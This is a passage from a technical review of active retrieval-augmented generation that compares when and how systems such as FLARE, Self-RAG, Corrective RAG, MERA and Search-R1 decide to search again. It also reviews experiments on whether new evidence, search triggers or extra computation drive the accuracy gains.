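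The researchers tested FLARE with a GPT-3.5 model on two-step questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, such as why the founder of Versus died. Accuracy was 39.4% with a single search and 51.0% with FLARE. Searching at every sentence with the previous sentence as the query, as IRCoT does, gave 39.0%. Using a draft of the next sentence as the query instead raised this to 48.8%, so most of FLARE's advantage over the IRCoT approach came from its choice of query rather than the timing of its searches.

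On those questions, the trigger's main benefit was fewer searches, because accuracy levelled off once FLARE searched for more than about 60% of sentences. On yes-or-no questions that required common sense, accuracy fell when FLARE searched for more than half of the sentences, so skipping needless searches also prevented errors.

Low confidence is a poor trigger for searching in a system that must rely only on retrieved evidence. FLARE drafts each sentence without the passages, so its confidence reflects whether the model knows a fact, not whether the packet contains it. A model that confidently places Alder in France would not search. To keep the input short, FLARE also discards the earlier passages whenever it searches again, so the final packet may lack the passage that named Mira.

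### Grading the passages or the draft

*Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trained versions of Llama 2 to request passages and criticise their own output by producing special tokens as they write. One type of token indicates whether to retrieve passages for the next sentence. Others indicate whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports the sentence fully, partially or not at all, and how useful the answer is. The researchers collected example ratings from GPT-4, trained a critic model on them, and used the critic to add tokens to 150,000 training examples.

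When Self-RAG retrieves passages, it writes a candidate sentence from each one, then ranks the candidates by their probability and ratings. A rating of "partially supported" lowers a candidate's rank but doesn't start another search. Self-RAG decides separately whether to retrieve more passages for the next sentence.

The 7B version of Self-RAG answered 54.9% of questions correctly on PopQA, which asks about little-known subjects. A Llama 2 model trained on the same questions and answers, without the special tokens, scored 48.7% when given retrieved passages. The tests did not include multi-step datasets such as MuSiQue, so we can learn little from them about how Self-RAG handles partial evidence.

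Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, trained a small model to grade how relevant each passage is to the question. The grades lead to one of three actions:

- If at least one passage scores above an upper threshold, the system labels the retrieval "Correct" and filters irrelevant text out of the passages.
- If every passage scores below a lower threshold, it labels the retrieval "Incorrect", discards the passages and searches the web.
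- In all other cases, it labels the retrieval "Ambiguous" and combines the filtered passages with web results.

This trigger can detect an irrelevant packet but is likely to miss a partial one. The passage "Mira founded Acme" might score high enough to prevent a web search even though the claim needs two more facts.

Deciding when to search also seems to have contributed only part of the benefit. With Llama 2 7B, accuracy on PopQA was 50.5% with ordinary RAG and 54.9% with the corrective method, but the corrective method scored only 49.8% without its filtering step. Treating every "Incorrect" case as "Ambiguous" lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points.

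*Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yalavarthi, 2026) found a similar pattern with a different answering model. On PopQA, a version that never searched again scored 54.4%, compared with 51.4% for a baseline that read only the top passage. Adding Wikipedia searches gave 53.2%. Each result comes from a single run, so the differences may be partly noise.

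The weakness of this trigger is clearer on the 40 questions about religion. The grader labelled the retrieval "Correct" more often than it used any other label, but the system answered only 5.0% of these questions correctly. Yalavarthi suggests that the passages were on topic but lacked the answer. An analysis of nine examples suggested that the grader mostly checks whether names in the question appear in the passage, which is evidence that the passage is relevant but not that it contains enough to answer the question.

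### Judging the question or the whole packet

A system can also choose its search strategy before it sees any evidence. Jeong, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive-RAG*, trained a small classifier to sort questions into those that need no retrieval, one search or several. They labelled each training question with the simplest strategy that answered it correctly. If all three failed, the label depended on whether the question came from a single-step or multi-step dataset.

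This saves time on questions such as "What is Paris the capital of?" But the classifier takes only the question as input, so it cannot detect that a search has failed. If it sends the Acme claim to the single-search route, the system will answer from whatever that search finds.

An explicit sufficiency check assesses the question and the retrieved evidence together, so it can respond directly to missing evidence. *Jev-Mem* (Jiang, Li and Li, 2026) uses such a check when searching an AI agent's memory of past interactions. After each round of searching, a small model estimates whether the evidence is sufficient, whether a required piece is missing, whether a contradiction is unresolved, and how useful another search would be.

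Jev-Mem stops searching if the evidence seems sufficient and neither a gap nor a contradiction seems likely. It also stops if another search seems unlikely to help. In the second case, the packet may still be incomplete, so a system that must rely on the packet should abstain.

On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, Jev-Mem scored 0.777, a relative improvement of 11.0% over the strongest competing system. That comparison covers the whole memory system, so it doesn't measure how much the stopping rule contributed.

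The table compares how these triggers would respond if the Acme packet lacked only the passage on Alder.

| Method | What starts another search | Response to the missing passage |
|---|---|---|
| FLARE | An uncertain word in the draft of the next sentence | Searches if the model is unsure which country Alder is in |
| Self-RAG | A token that requests retrieval | May rate the draft as partially supported, but that rating starts no search |
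| Corrective RAG | No passage with a high relevance score | Probably does not search, because the other passages are relevant |
| Adaptive-RAG | A classifier's judgement that the question needs several searches | Depends on the wording of the question, whatever the packet contains |
| Sufficiency check | A judgement that the packet lacks something | Searches if the check detects the gap |

The sufficiency check suits this purpose best in principle, but it can be no better than the detectors in the previous section, which often missed partial evidence.

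### Agents that learn when to search

Search agents trained by reinforcement learning can start searches without a separate trigger. In *Search-R1* (2025), the model writes out its reasoning and puts a query between special markers to search for more information. A program runs the search and returns the results, and the model continues until it gives an answer. Training makes the choices that led to right answers more likely, including when to search, what to search for and when to stop.

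*ReSearch* (2025) takes a similar approach. It trains the model without examples of good reasoning to imitate, using GRPO, the method described earlier that compares several attempts at the same question.

In *Search-R1*, the two models tested performed 41% and 20% better on average than they did with RAG baselines that used the same retriever and training data. These are relative gains, so a 41% gain would raise a score from 30% to about 42%.

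An agent of this kind may write out whether its packet is sufficient and which fact is missing, but training that rewards only the final answer doesn't require it to do either. That fits Yang and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that Search-R1 almost never abstained under its original prompt.

### Writing the next query

Once a system has decided to search, it could reuse the original question or have a language model write something better. In *INTEGROUND*, Cheng and colleagues compared the original claim with three ways of adding to it:

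- Query expansion has the model write a passage that might support or refute the claim.
- Decomposition splits the claim into smaller statements without adding information.
- Premise abduction has the model infer which premises would prove the claim.

For the Acme claim, query expansion might produce an imaginary company history that names the wrong founder. Decomposition might give "Acme has a founder" and "the founder was born in France". Premise abduction might add that the founder was born in some city and that the city is in France. That last premise resembles the passage on Alder, even though it doesn't name the city.

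Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B to write the queries. They measured recall, the share of needed pieces of evidence that appeared in the top five results. The figures below are averages over four retrievers, one that matches words and three that compare numerical representations.

| Dataset | Original claim | Query expansion | Decomposition into facts | Premise abduction |
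|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 66.6% | 62.6% | 66.6% | 64.9% |
| WiCE | 61.6% | 53.3% | 59.0% | 56.8% |
| HotpotQA | 72.2% | 72.7% | 70.9% | 74.2% |
| MuSiQue | 62.0% | 68.4% | 60.6% | 69.6% |

Premise abduction did best overall, but it beat the original claim by an average of only 0.7 points across the four datasets. It did worse than the original claim on WiCE with every retriever, and it cut recall on EntailmentBank from 64.4% to 56.3% with the word-matching retriever.

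Query expansion lowered recall in 10 of the 16 combinations of dataset and retriever. The largest drop was on WiCE, from 61.1% to 48.5% with the word-matching retriever. Decomposition rarely helped, probably because it adds nothing that the claim doesn't already contain.

Whether adding text to a query helps seems to depend on how closely the claim resembles its evidence. One WiCE claim is that Salih won an election by 219 votes to 22, and the source contains the name and both numbers, so extra text can only dilute the query. A MuSiQue claim refers to the maker of the Acura Legend, but one of the needed passages refers to Honda. A model that remembers who makes the car can add "Honda" to the query.

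A model can use its memory to write a query without breaking the confinement rule, because a guess in the query only affects what the search finds. The answer can still come entirely from the retrieved passages.

Cheng and colleagues also had the model read the first results, identify the missing information and write three to five new queries, including some that might find evidence against the claim. This improved retrieval with each way of writing queries, and most of them then did better than searching for the original claim. Query expansion and decomposition improved the most. Part of the benefit may have come from searching twice, since the original claim was used for only one search.

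Each claim in these tests also came with its own pool of evidence, averaging between 20 and 85 pieces. A collection of millions of passages would contain many more irrelevant ones for a poor query to retrieve.

### A system that keeps a record of verified evidence

*Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes MERA, a system that carries out every step of the active retrieval loop. MERA answers questions about long conversation histories, where the evidence may be scattered over many messages.

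Before any question arrives, a language model breaks each message into short facts that make sense on their own. MERA stores these facts in a searchable index, along with the speaker, the date and the source message. For each question, it then works as follows:

1. A language model picks out the main people, events and concepts in the question and starts an evidence record.
2. A small model, called the planner, compares the question with the record and writes a few structured requests. Each request describes the missing fact and lists key names and broad topics.
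3. The retriever searches the whole index for each request. It groups facts from the same message and skips anything MERA has already seen.
4. A larger model, called the verifier, keeps only the facts that help answer the question. It adds them to the record as a network of people, things and relations, each linked to its source.
5. The loop stops when the planner or verifier judges the evidence sufficient, when several rounds produce nothing new, or when it reaches a limit of ten rounds.
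6. A language model answers from the verified record.

The record also includes earlier queries and dead ends, which helps the planner avoid repeating itself. If two messages give different values for the same thing, MERA keeps both, since a fact may have changed between conversations.

One test question asked MERA on which social media platform the user had gained the most followers over the past month. In the first round, MERA found that the user's Twitter following had grown from 420 to 540, while their Facebook following had stayed at about 800. In the second round, it searched for both platforms by name but added no new platform to the record. In the third, it found that the user had gained about 200 followers on TikTok in three weeks. It searched for TikTok by name in the fourth round and eventually gave the right answer.

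After the first round, the record already seemed to support the wrong answer, Twitter. A sufficiency check that required only a plausible answer would have ended the search there. MERA kept searching partly because the planner also repeated a broad request for the platform with the largest increase. The search ended because it had stopped finding anything new.

#### Training the planner

Deng and colleagues trained the planner with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for finding missing evidence rather than for a correct final answer. Each training question came with a list of the messages needed to answer it. Let *x* be the share of the still-missing messages that a set of requests finds, and *p* the share of all needed messages found before those requests. The main reward is *x*[1 + *p*(1 − *x*)].

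Suppose a question needs four messages and MERA has found two, so *p* is 0.5. If it then finds one of the remaining two, *x* is 0.5 and the retrieval reward is 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.625. Finding both earns 1, and retrieving only messages it already had earns 0. Queries with different wording earn the same retrieval reward if they find the same missing messages.

This reward gives the planner immediate feedback on whether its requests worked. A reward for the final answer would also depend on how well the other models read the evidence and reasoned from it.

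#### Results

Deng and colleagues tested MERA on the 1,986 questions in LoCoMo and on 101 from LongMemEval-S, which places a little relevant evidence among many past conversations. A language model judged the answers. The table shows accuracy with Qwen3 30B as both the verifier and the answering model.

| Method | LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation, no search | 74.9% | 54.8% |
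| Single search | 67.0% | 60.8% |
| IRCoT | 62.3% | 55.4% |
| MERA, untrained 0.6B planner | 68.4% | 59.8% |
| MERA, untrained 30B planner | 73.3% | 67.3% |
| MERA, trained 0.6B planner | 77.4% | 71.3% |

With an untrained small planner, MERA did little better than a single search on LoCoMo and slightly worse on LongMemEval-S. Searching repeatedly is evidently not enough if the queries are poor. Training the planner raised accuracy by 9.0 points on LoCoMo and 11.5 points on LongMemEval-S. The small trained planner also beat an untrained one 50 times its size, though by only four questions on LongMemEval-S.

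On LoCoMo, the trained system beat a model that read the whole conversation by only 2.5 points. With GPT-4o mini in place of Qwen3 30B, reading the whole conversation did better, by 71.8% to 67.0%. Repeated search may therefore be unnecessary when all the evidence fits into the model's input.

Later rounds found evidence that the first round missed. On LoCoMo, the trained system had found 55.5% of the needed messages after one round and 80.5% by the end. On LongMemEval-S, the share rose from 84.9% to 98.9%. At least 92% of the improvement after the first round on LoCoMo came by round five.

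On LongMemEval-S, MERA with the trained planner stopped in only 10.9% of cases because it judged the evidence sufficient. In 80.4% it stopped because further searching found nothing new, and in 8.7% because it had reached the limit. Its high recall there came more from continued searching than from recognising when the evidence was complete.

The evidence record seems to matter too. When the researchers replaced it with a plain list of accepted facts, the trained system's accuracy fell by 14.4 points on LoCoMo and 16.2 on LongMemEval-S. With the plain list, the untrained 30B planner also did better than the trained small one. The change also removed the steps that maintained the record, so we can't attribute the whole loss to its structure.

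The benefit of training the planner depended heavily on the retriever. With dense retrieval on LoCoMo, training raised the share of needed messages found from 51.4% to 80.5%. In a separate test with keyword search, the untrained planner already found 76.1%, and training added only 1.5 points. Much of what the planner learned may therefore have been how to write queries that suited one retriever.

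MERA used more tokens per question than IRCoT on LoCoMo (about 15,300 compared with 4,400) but slightly fewer on LongMemEval-S (17,400 compared with 19,300). Answering a LongMemEval-S question took an average of 48 seconds with the trained planner and 156 seconds with the 30B planner.

### Feedback during a search and feedback during training

Researchers use *feedback* for two processes. At run time, feedback about the current packet starts or guides another search for the same question. During training, feedback changes the retriever, which may then search only once per question.

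Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Relevance to Utility*, trained a retriever using feedback from a separate model, the verifier. For each FEVER claim, the retriever chose evidence from 25 candidate sentences. The verifier then predicted the verdict twice, once from the annotators' evidence and once from the retriever's. The training loss was the difference between the probabilities the verifier gave the correct label in the two cases.

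Suppose the verifier gives the correct label a probability of 95% with the annotators' evidence and 60% with the retriever's. The loss is the difference, 0.35, and training adjusts the retriever to reduce it. The researchers combined this loss with ordinary training on which sentences the annotators had marked as evidence.

The trained retriever scored an F1 of 78.8% for finding evidence, compared with 63.7% for the best earlier system tested on the same claims. A version trained without the verifier's feedback scored 76.1%, so most of the gain did not depend on the verifier. When five existing fact-checking models used the evidence the trained retriever found, their label accuracy rose by 0.5 to 2.4 points.

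The retriever gained precision partly by returning fewer sentences, and it found 78.3% of the annotated evidence, compared with 87.5% for one earlier system. If it leaves out a needed sentence, the system can't recover it, because there is no second search. These results support training retrievers on what helps a verifier, but they aren't evidence that searching again helps.

MERA uses both kinds of feedback. Its planner was trained with the reward for finding missing messages, and the record of verified evidence guides each search at run time. Comparing trained and untrained planners measures the effect of the training, while the rise in recall between rounds shows what the later searches add.

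## Does new evidence correct an unsupported answer?

A system that searches again usually gives the model new passages and another turn of reasoning, and it has a trigger that selects which questions get the extra search. Any of these could explain why it answers more questions correctly than a system that searches once. To test whether feedback-triggered retrieval helps, an experiment must keep the model and the number of calls fixed and change only one thing at a time.

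| Possible source of the benefit | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| New information | Whether the extra turn supplies the missing fact | The model, its earlier answer and the number of turns |
| Trigger | Which questions get a search | The model, the retriever and the number of searches |
| Extra computation | How many turns the model gets, or how much it can write | The evidence |

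Suppose a model has returned *supported* for the Acme claim without seeing any passage about which country Alder is in. We could continue from that answer twice, once with a passage that places Alder in Belgium and once with an empty search result. If the model withdraws its verdict only when it sees the passage, the new information caused the withdrawal, not the extra turn.

### Replaying unsupported answers

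In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) ran an experiment of this kind with artificial tables. Each table described five candidates but lacked one value that could change the answer. The model had to name the one candidate that met a rule or reply that the answer was not established. The prompt stated that a missing value was unknown, not false, and that the model could look it up with a single tool call.

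In one task, a candidate needed *yes* in three fields to qualify. Lucas had all three, while Emma had two and her third value was missing. Qwen3 32B reasoned that both would qualify if Emma's missing value were *yes*. It then excluded Emma because the value was unconfirmed, and named Lucas without using the tool.

To detect unsupported answers, a program tried every possible value in the empty field. If the correct answer depended on the value, any definite answer was unsupported. The program needed no answer key, so it also caught unsupported answers that happened to be correct.

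Qwen answered 256 prompts twice each and made an unsupported claim in 33 of the 512 responses (6.4%). Of the 31 prompts that produced the error, 29 did so in only one of the two attempts, so the error depended partly on chance.

Bronder then restored the conversation to the point of each unsupported claim and continued it in three ways:

| What the tool returned | What happened to the 33 claims |
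|---|---|
| Evidence against the answer | Qwen withdrew all 33 |
| No information | Qwen withdrew none |
| Evidence for the answer | Qwen kept all 33 |

The three tool responses differed only in a one-letter code, which the prompt had explained. Bronder changed the meanings of the letters between prompts, so Qwen could not have succeeded by withdrawing its answer whenever it saw a particular letter.

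The extra turn therefore had no effect unless it added information. Searches in real systems often fail. If other models behave as Qwen did, a system can't rely on the model to withdraw a speculative verdict after an empty search, and needs a separate rule to change it to "not enough information" (NEI).

### An automatic check

Bronder also tested a simple feedback trigger on 64 tasks with a missing value. Whenever Qwen gave an unsupported answer, the program fetched the value and asked the model to continue. Qwen gave 21 such answers, of which 10 were wrong and 11 were right by luck. With the new evidence, it corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept the other 11.

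With new evidence, the number of correct answers rose from 54 to 64 out of 64, and the number supported by the evidence rose from 43 to 64. In a follow-up on the 21 cases where the answer was initially unsupported, an extra turn that added no information changed none of the answers.

Gemma 4 31B called the tool in all 512 of its first responses, so it made no unsupported claims to correct. Gemma may have recognised that it needed the missing value, or it may call a tool whenever one is available. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because every task given to Gemma had a missing value.

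These results come from one independent researcher, two models on a local workstation and two kinds of artificial table. The raw records are in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet check them. The replays tested whether a model withdraws a definite answer, but not whether it moves from "not established" to a definite answer when new evidence allows it.

The biggest limitation is that the program could identify exactly which fact was missing and the tool always returned it. A search of real documents offers neither advantage. If the tool had found the missing fact only half the time, the check would probably have corrected about five of the ten wrong answers. The experiment is good evidence that a model can use a decisive fact when given one, but its results probably overstate what a real search would achieve.

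### Searching or abstaining when a judge is uncertain

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, tested a trigger with real web searches. A language model acted as a judge of whether another model had answered a question correctly. The system worked in three steps:

1. The judge gives a verdict of true or false from memory. If its uncertainty is below a threshold, the system accepts the verdict.
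2. Otherwise, the system searches the web for the original question and gives the judge the top three results. The judge gives a new verdict, which the system accepts if the uncertainty is below a second threshold.
3. If the judge is still too uncertain, the system abstains and leaves the case to a person.

The measure of uncertainty was entropy, which is highest when the judge gives *true* and *false* equal probability and falls toward zero as the probability of either approaches 100%.

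In one case, the judge relied on memory and accepted the claim that Steve Carell voiced Jack Kahuna Laguna in *SpongeBob SquarePants*. It corrected its verdict after the search results named Johnny Depp. The table shows how often Qwen3 8B judged correctly with and without a search, before any abstention.

| Dataset | Judging Qwen3 8B, no search | Judging Qwen3 8B, with search | Judging Llama 3.1 70B, no search | Judging Llama 3.1 70B, with search |
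|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 71% | 84% | 78% | 81% |
| Natural Questions | 54% | 79% | 63% | 71% |
| PopQA | 44% | 88% | 61% | 77% |
| HotpotQA | 58% | 76% | 65% | 69% |

Searching improved accuracy for all four judges on every dataset, though by much less when they judged the larger model's answers.

#### What the risk guarantee assumes

The system also lets a user limit the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong. It chooses the two thresholds from labelled examples, using a cautious estimate of the error rate. For example, if a pair of thresholds accepts 200 verdicts and 30 are wrong, the observed error rate is 15%, but the true rate could be higher. The 95% upper bound is about 19.8%, so this pair would just satisfy a limit of 20%.

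The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- New cases resemble the labelled examples, and the judge and the answering model stay the same.
- Search results remain about as reliable as they were. When Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches three months later, many of the pages had changed, but the error rate stayed within the limit.
- The thresholds are fixed in advance, or the calculation corrects for having tried many pairs.

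In their main experiments, Badshah and colleagues didn't meet the last condition, because they chose the pair that accepted the most verdicts on the labelled examples. The observed error rates still stayed within the limits in all 32 combinations of models and datasets. But a strict correction reduces coverage, here the share of verdicts the system accepts. For Qwen3 8B with a 20% error limit, coverage fell from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA and from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions. They consider the correction stricter than necessary.

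The guarantee also covers only wrong verdicts, not unsupported ones. The system accepts confident verdicts from memory, and it prompts the judge to use its best judgement if the search results are inconclusive. Someone who needs every verdict to rest on retrieved evidence would have to change both the acceptance rule and the prompt.

#### A second attempt without evidence

To test whether the retrieved evidence caused the higher coverage, the researchers replaced the second step with alternatives without a search. The table shows coverage for Qwen3 8B with a 20% error limit.

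| Second step | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 5% |
| Judge checks its own verdict | 60% | 7% |
| Judge gets the search prompt with no results in it | 83% | 57% |
| Judge gets the search prompt with results | 100% | 74% |

Coverage on HotpotQA was 57% with the empty search prompt, which Badshah and colleagues overlook when they state that coverage without retrieval was at most 7%. About three-quarters of the increase on HotpotQA therefore came without any new evidence. With a 10% error limit, coverage was slightly higher with the empty prompt (9%) than with real search results (4%).

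Asking the judge to check itself had little effect, so a second attempt alone doesn't explain the improvement. Something about the wording of the search prompt must have made the judge's verdicts more accurate or its uncertainty more informative. This doesn't contradict Bronder's result, since coverage can rise without the model changing any particular answer. But it does show that we can't assume all of a search system's benefit comes from new evidence.

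#### Errors that remain after a search

Even with search results, Qwen3 8B misjudged 24% of the HotpotQA answers from its own model. Badshah and colleagues describe four kinds of remaining error, without counting them:

- The question was ambiguous and the search returned pages on something else.
- The results were relevant but lacked the specific fact.
- The results contained the fact, but the judge still reached the wrong verdict, for example because the exact words of the answer did not appear.
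- The judge may have been right, but the model that labelled the answers disagreed.

A follow-up search might fix the second kind of error, where the evidence is partial. But this system searches only once, using the original question as its query, so it never searches for the specific missing fact.

On 14–29% of questions, depending on the dataset, the search results made the judge less certain. This can be useful, because the system can then abstain.

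### Does a better trigger produce better answers?

If searching helps, a developer could search for every question. A trigger that decides when to search improves on this policy only if it saves searches or avoids harmful ones.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfRAG*, trained Llama 3.1 70B to reply that it was unsure when it could not answer a factual question correctly. They asked it simple questions and built 3,000 training examples from its results. The target reply was the correct answer if the model had been right, and "I am unsure about the answer" if it had not. The prompt also included an instruction to answer only if confident. They called the trained model ConfQA and used its "unsure" reply to trigger a search.

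| Policy | SimpleQA, right | SimpleQA, wrong | Median time | CRAG, right | CRAG, wrong | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 20.0% | 35.9% | 0.5 s | 58.7% | 25.7% | 0.5 s |
| Search when unsure | 77.2% | 11.5% | 1.8 s | 62.3% | 23.5% | 1.3 s |
| Always search | 78.1% | 10.5% | 1.9 s | 61.1% | 23.8% | 1.9 s |

Compared with always searching, the trigger saved time and hardly changed accuracy. It saved little time on SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, because ConfQA was unsure about 93.1% of the questions. On CRAG, which has easier questions and some that require reasoning, it cut the median time by about a third.

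ConfQA can also work without retrieval, but its training removes many correct answers along with the wrong ones. On CRAG, wrong answers fell from 25.7% to 4.4% and correct answers fell from 58.7% to 39.4%.

#### Thirty-five ways to decide

Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) compared eight published retrieval systems with 27 simpler estimates of uncertainty in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*. They ran every method with Llama 3.1 8B and keyword search over Wikipedia, and counted how often each one called the model and the retriever. The table shows results on 500 questions from each of two multi-step datasets, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA.

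| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | Model calls | Searches | 2Wiki accuracy | Model calls | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 28.6% | 1.0 | 0 | 31.8% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always search once | 41.0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 37.4% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Best uncertainty estimate | 41.4% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 38.4% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| IRCoT | 43.8% | 3.5 | 3.5 | 45.4% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| FLARE | 37.2% | 5.1 | 4.1 | 42.4% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
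| DRAGIN | 43.0% | 5.1 | 2.6 | 45.6% | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| Rowen Hybrid | 35.4% | 59.8 | 7.6 | 44.4% | 61.8 | 7.9 |

DRAGIN resembles FLARE but ignores uncertainty about common words and writes its queries differently. Rowen Hybrid searches when the model's English and Chinese answers differ or when another model gives a different answer.

The uncertainty estimates triggered a search for almost every multi-step question, so they unsurprisingly matched the policy of always searching once. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that these estimates perform about as well as the more complex systems with far less computation. That is roughly true on HotpotQA, but on 2Wiki the best systems with repeated searches were about seven points more accurate.

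That lead more likely came from the extra searches or the reasoning between them than from a better trigger. DRAGIN's signal was no better than chance at predicting which of these questions the model could answer from memory, and IRCoT did about as well while searching at every step until it reached an answer. But extra computation alone was not enough. Rowen Hybrid called the model about 60 times per question and did worse on HotpotQA than a single search.

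The trigger was more useful on TriviaQA, where most questions need only one fact. Always searching lowered accuracy from 63.6% to 61.0%, perhaps because irrelevant passages misled the model. With the best uncertainty estimate, the model searched for only 28% of the questions and reached 66.2%.

#### Giving every trigger the same number of searches

A trigger can look better than another merely because it searches more often. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Active RAG Retrieve?*, removed this advantage by making each trigger choose exactly half of the questions for retrieval. The model answered the others from memory. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored as follows:

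| Questions that got retrieved passages | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 15.4% |
| A random half | 27.9% |
| The half chosen by the best trigger | 32.7% |
| The best possible half | 45.9% |
| All | 43.4% |

The two best triggers were the model's lowest confidence in any word of its draft and a small classifier that combined several signals. Each beat random choice by 4.8 points, about 27% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought. The gains over random choice were similar for two other small models, at 3.4 and 5.0 points.

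Searching for every question did much better than searching only for the half selected by the best trigger. A developer who can run that many searches would therefore gain more from searching more often than from improving the trigger. Retrieval made a correct answer wrong in only 4.0% of cases and corrected a wrong one in 31.9%. On 2Wiki, these rates were 8.8% and 15.9%, so a good trigger could prevent more harm there.

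These triggers decide whether to retrieve at all, mostly based on signs of what the model knows. Qian and colleagues used very small models and did not test a trigger that examines a partial packet and starts another search.

### How many searches are worth making?

McCleary and Ghawaly (2026), in *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*, gave six models a limit of one, two, three or unlimited searches. Each search returned five passages, and the models could stop early. The researchers report that accuracy rises up to about three searches and then levels off. We averaged their published results across the six models:

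| Dataset | One search | Two | Three | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59.2% | 67.5% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| HotpotQA | 56.1% | 71.3% | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 17.4% | 24.9% | 28.5% | 34.4% |

The plateau is clear on HotpotQA, where most questions take two steps. On the other two datasets, accuracy kept rising after three searches. Individual models also differed. On HotpotQA, o4-mini's accuracy rose from 86.7% with three searches to 92.9% with no limit, while Qwen3 14B's fell from 69.4% to 64.5%.

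An extra search also gives the model another turn, so these averages combine the effects of new information and more computation. Another part of the experiment limited how much the models could write, which helps to separate the two effects. On 2Wiki, GPT-4.1 mini scored 55.8% with unlimited searches and only 500 tokens of output, but 30.6% with one search and 16,000 tokens, so more searching clearly helped more than more writing. On HotpotQA, the first setup scored 58.3% and the second 66.4%, so the model needed enough output to combine the evidence as well as enough searches to find it.

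Better retrieval can also replace some of the extra searching. On HotpotQA, combining keyword and dense search and then reranking the results raised accuracy by an average of 9.3 points over keyword search. Having the model plan its searches in advance raised accuracy by 5.7 points. McCleary and Ghawaly did not include a system that searches once and then answers, so their results don't show how much an agent gains over one.

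Harder questions can justify many more searches. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), the typical attempt used 14 to 33 searches, and an estimate suggests that limiting agents to 20 searches would preserve at most 86–92% of each agent's accuracy. Accuracy rose with the share of needed evidence retrieved.

But a higher search limit doesn't always improve accuracy. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), which tests web research on Korean topics, increasing the limit from 10 to 20 searches lowered accuracy by 1.0% for Gemma 4 31B and raised it by 4.0% for K-EXAONE. Most models used more searches on the questions they got wrong, probably because those questions were harder. Pavlíček and colleagues also cite FIRE, a fact-checking system in which forced searches raised the cost without improving accuracy.

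### The same search, better aimed

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Scheduler Is a Hidden Retriever*, varied how much a model had read before it wrote the query for its only search. They built packets of six documents that lacked one needed document, and showed the model the six one at a time. The model wrote its query after reading either two documents or all six, but it always saw all six before answering.

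In a recorded example, the model had to say which of two films had the director who died first. In one run, it had already read one director's name, so it used its search to find the date of death. In another run, it had not yet seen the name, so it used its search to identify the director. The document with the name arrived soon afterwards, but the model had no search left to find the date.

On 2Wiki questions of this type, DeepSeek V4 Flash found the missing document in 13.2% of runs when it decided early and 79.6% when it waited. Waiting raised its accuracy by 30.3 points, to 89.8%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 36.1 points. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, waiting made searches more likely to find the missing document, but accuracy hardly changed.

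Even with all the documents, the model could fail to detect that a fact was missing. In the runs above, DeepSeek took notes on each document as it arrived. When it instead read all six together, it almost never searched, and its accuracy was only 66.4%. Reading documents one at a time and keeping notes may have made the gap easier to detect.

A second search can make up for a poor first one. When Ren and colleagues allowed two searches on another set of questions, deciding early was slightly more accurate than waiting (43.6% vs. 40.9%). It also used more searches on average (1.54 vs. 1.13).

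### Information, trigger or extra computation?

New information seems to be the main reason that another search improves answers. Bronder provides the clearest evidence, because the replays changed almost nothing else. The ConfQA results also fit this explanation, as retrieval raised correct answers on SimpleQA from 20.0% to about 78%, with or without a trigger to control when to search. The main exception is Badshah and colleagues' experiment, where the judge gained much of its coverage from a different prompt that contained no search results.

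Triggers that only decide whether to search have a smaller effect on accuracy. They mostly save time and money, though they can also prevent errors caused by misleading passages. Identifying the missing fact before writing the query can matter much more, as Ren and colleagues found on 2Wiki. Recognising that something is missing is therefore most useful when it also guides the search.

Extra computation helps when the model has evidence to combine or searches to plan, but it does little to make up for a missing fact. Its contribution is the hardest to estimate because most systems that search more also call the model more often.

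None of these experiments tests the whole proposal under realistic conditions. Bronder's trigger detects missing evidence, but it was tested on tables with a perfect tool. Qian and colleagues match the number of searches, but their triggers don't examine partial packets. A better test would start with real partial packets that a model has already used to answer a question. It would then compare searching for the missing fact, repeating the original query and taking an extra turn without searching, with the same number of model calls for each.

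## Does repeated search make fact-checking more accurate?

Pavlíček and colleagues compared a single search with several kinds of repeated search and found that repeated search did not clearly improve accuracy, although it took about two to ten times as many model calls. They saved every evidence packet so they could check whether the evidence had reached the model before attributing a wrong verdict to the search. Some other studies report gains, but most of them either compared searching with not searching or left out the verdict "not enough information" (NEI).

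### Five ways to search

The experiment used 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 100 from AVeriTeC, and 93 from FEVER 2.0, which includes claims written to fool fact-checking systems. The FEVER and FEVER 2.0 claims were split about equally between supported, refuted and not enough information (NEI). Of the AVeriTeC claims, 66 were refuted and only seven were NEI, so a system that always answered *refuted* would score 66% on that set.

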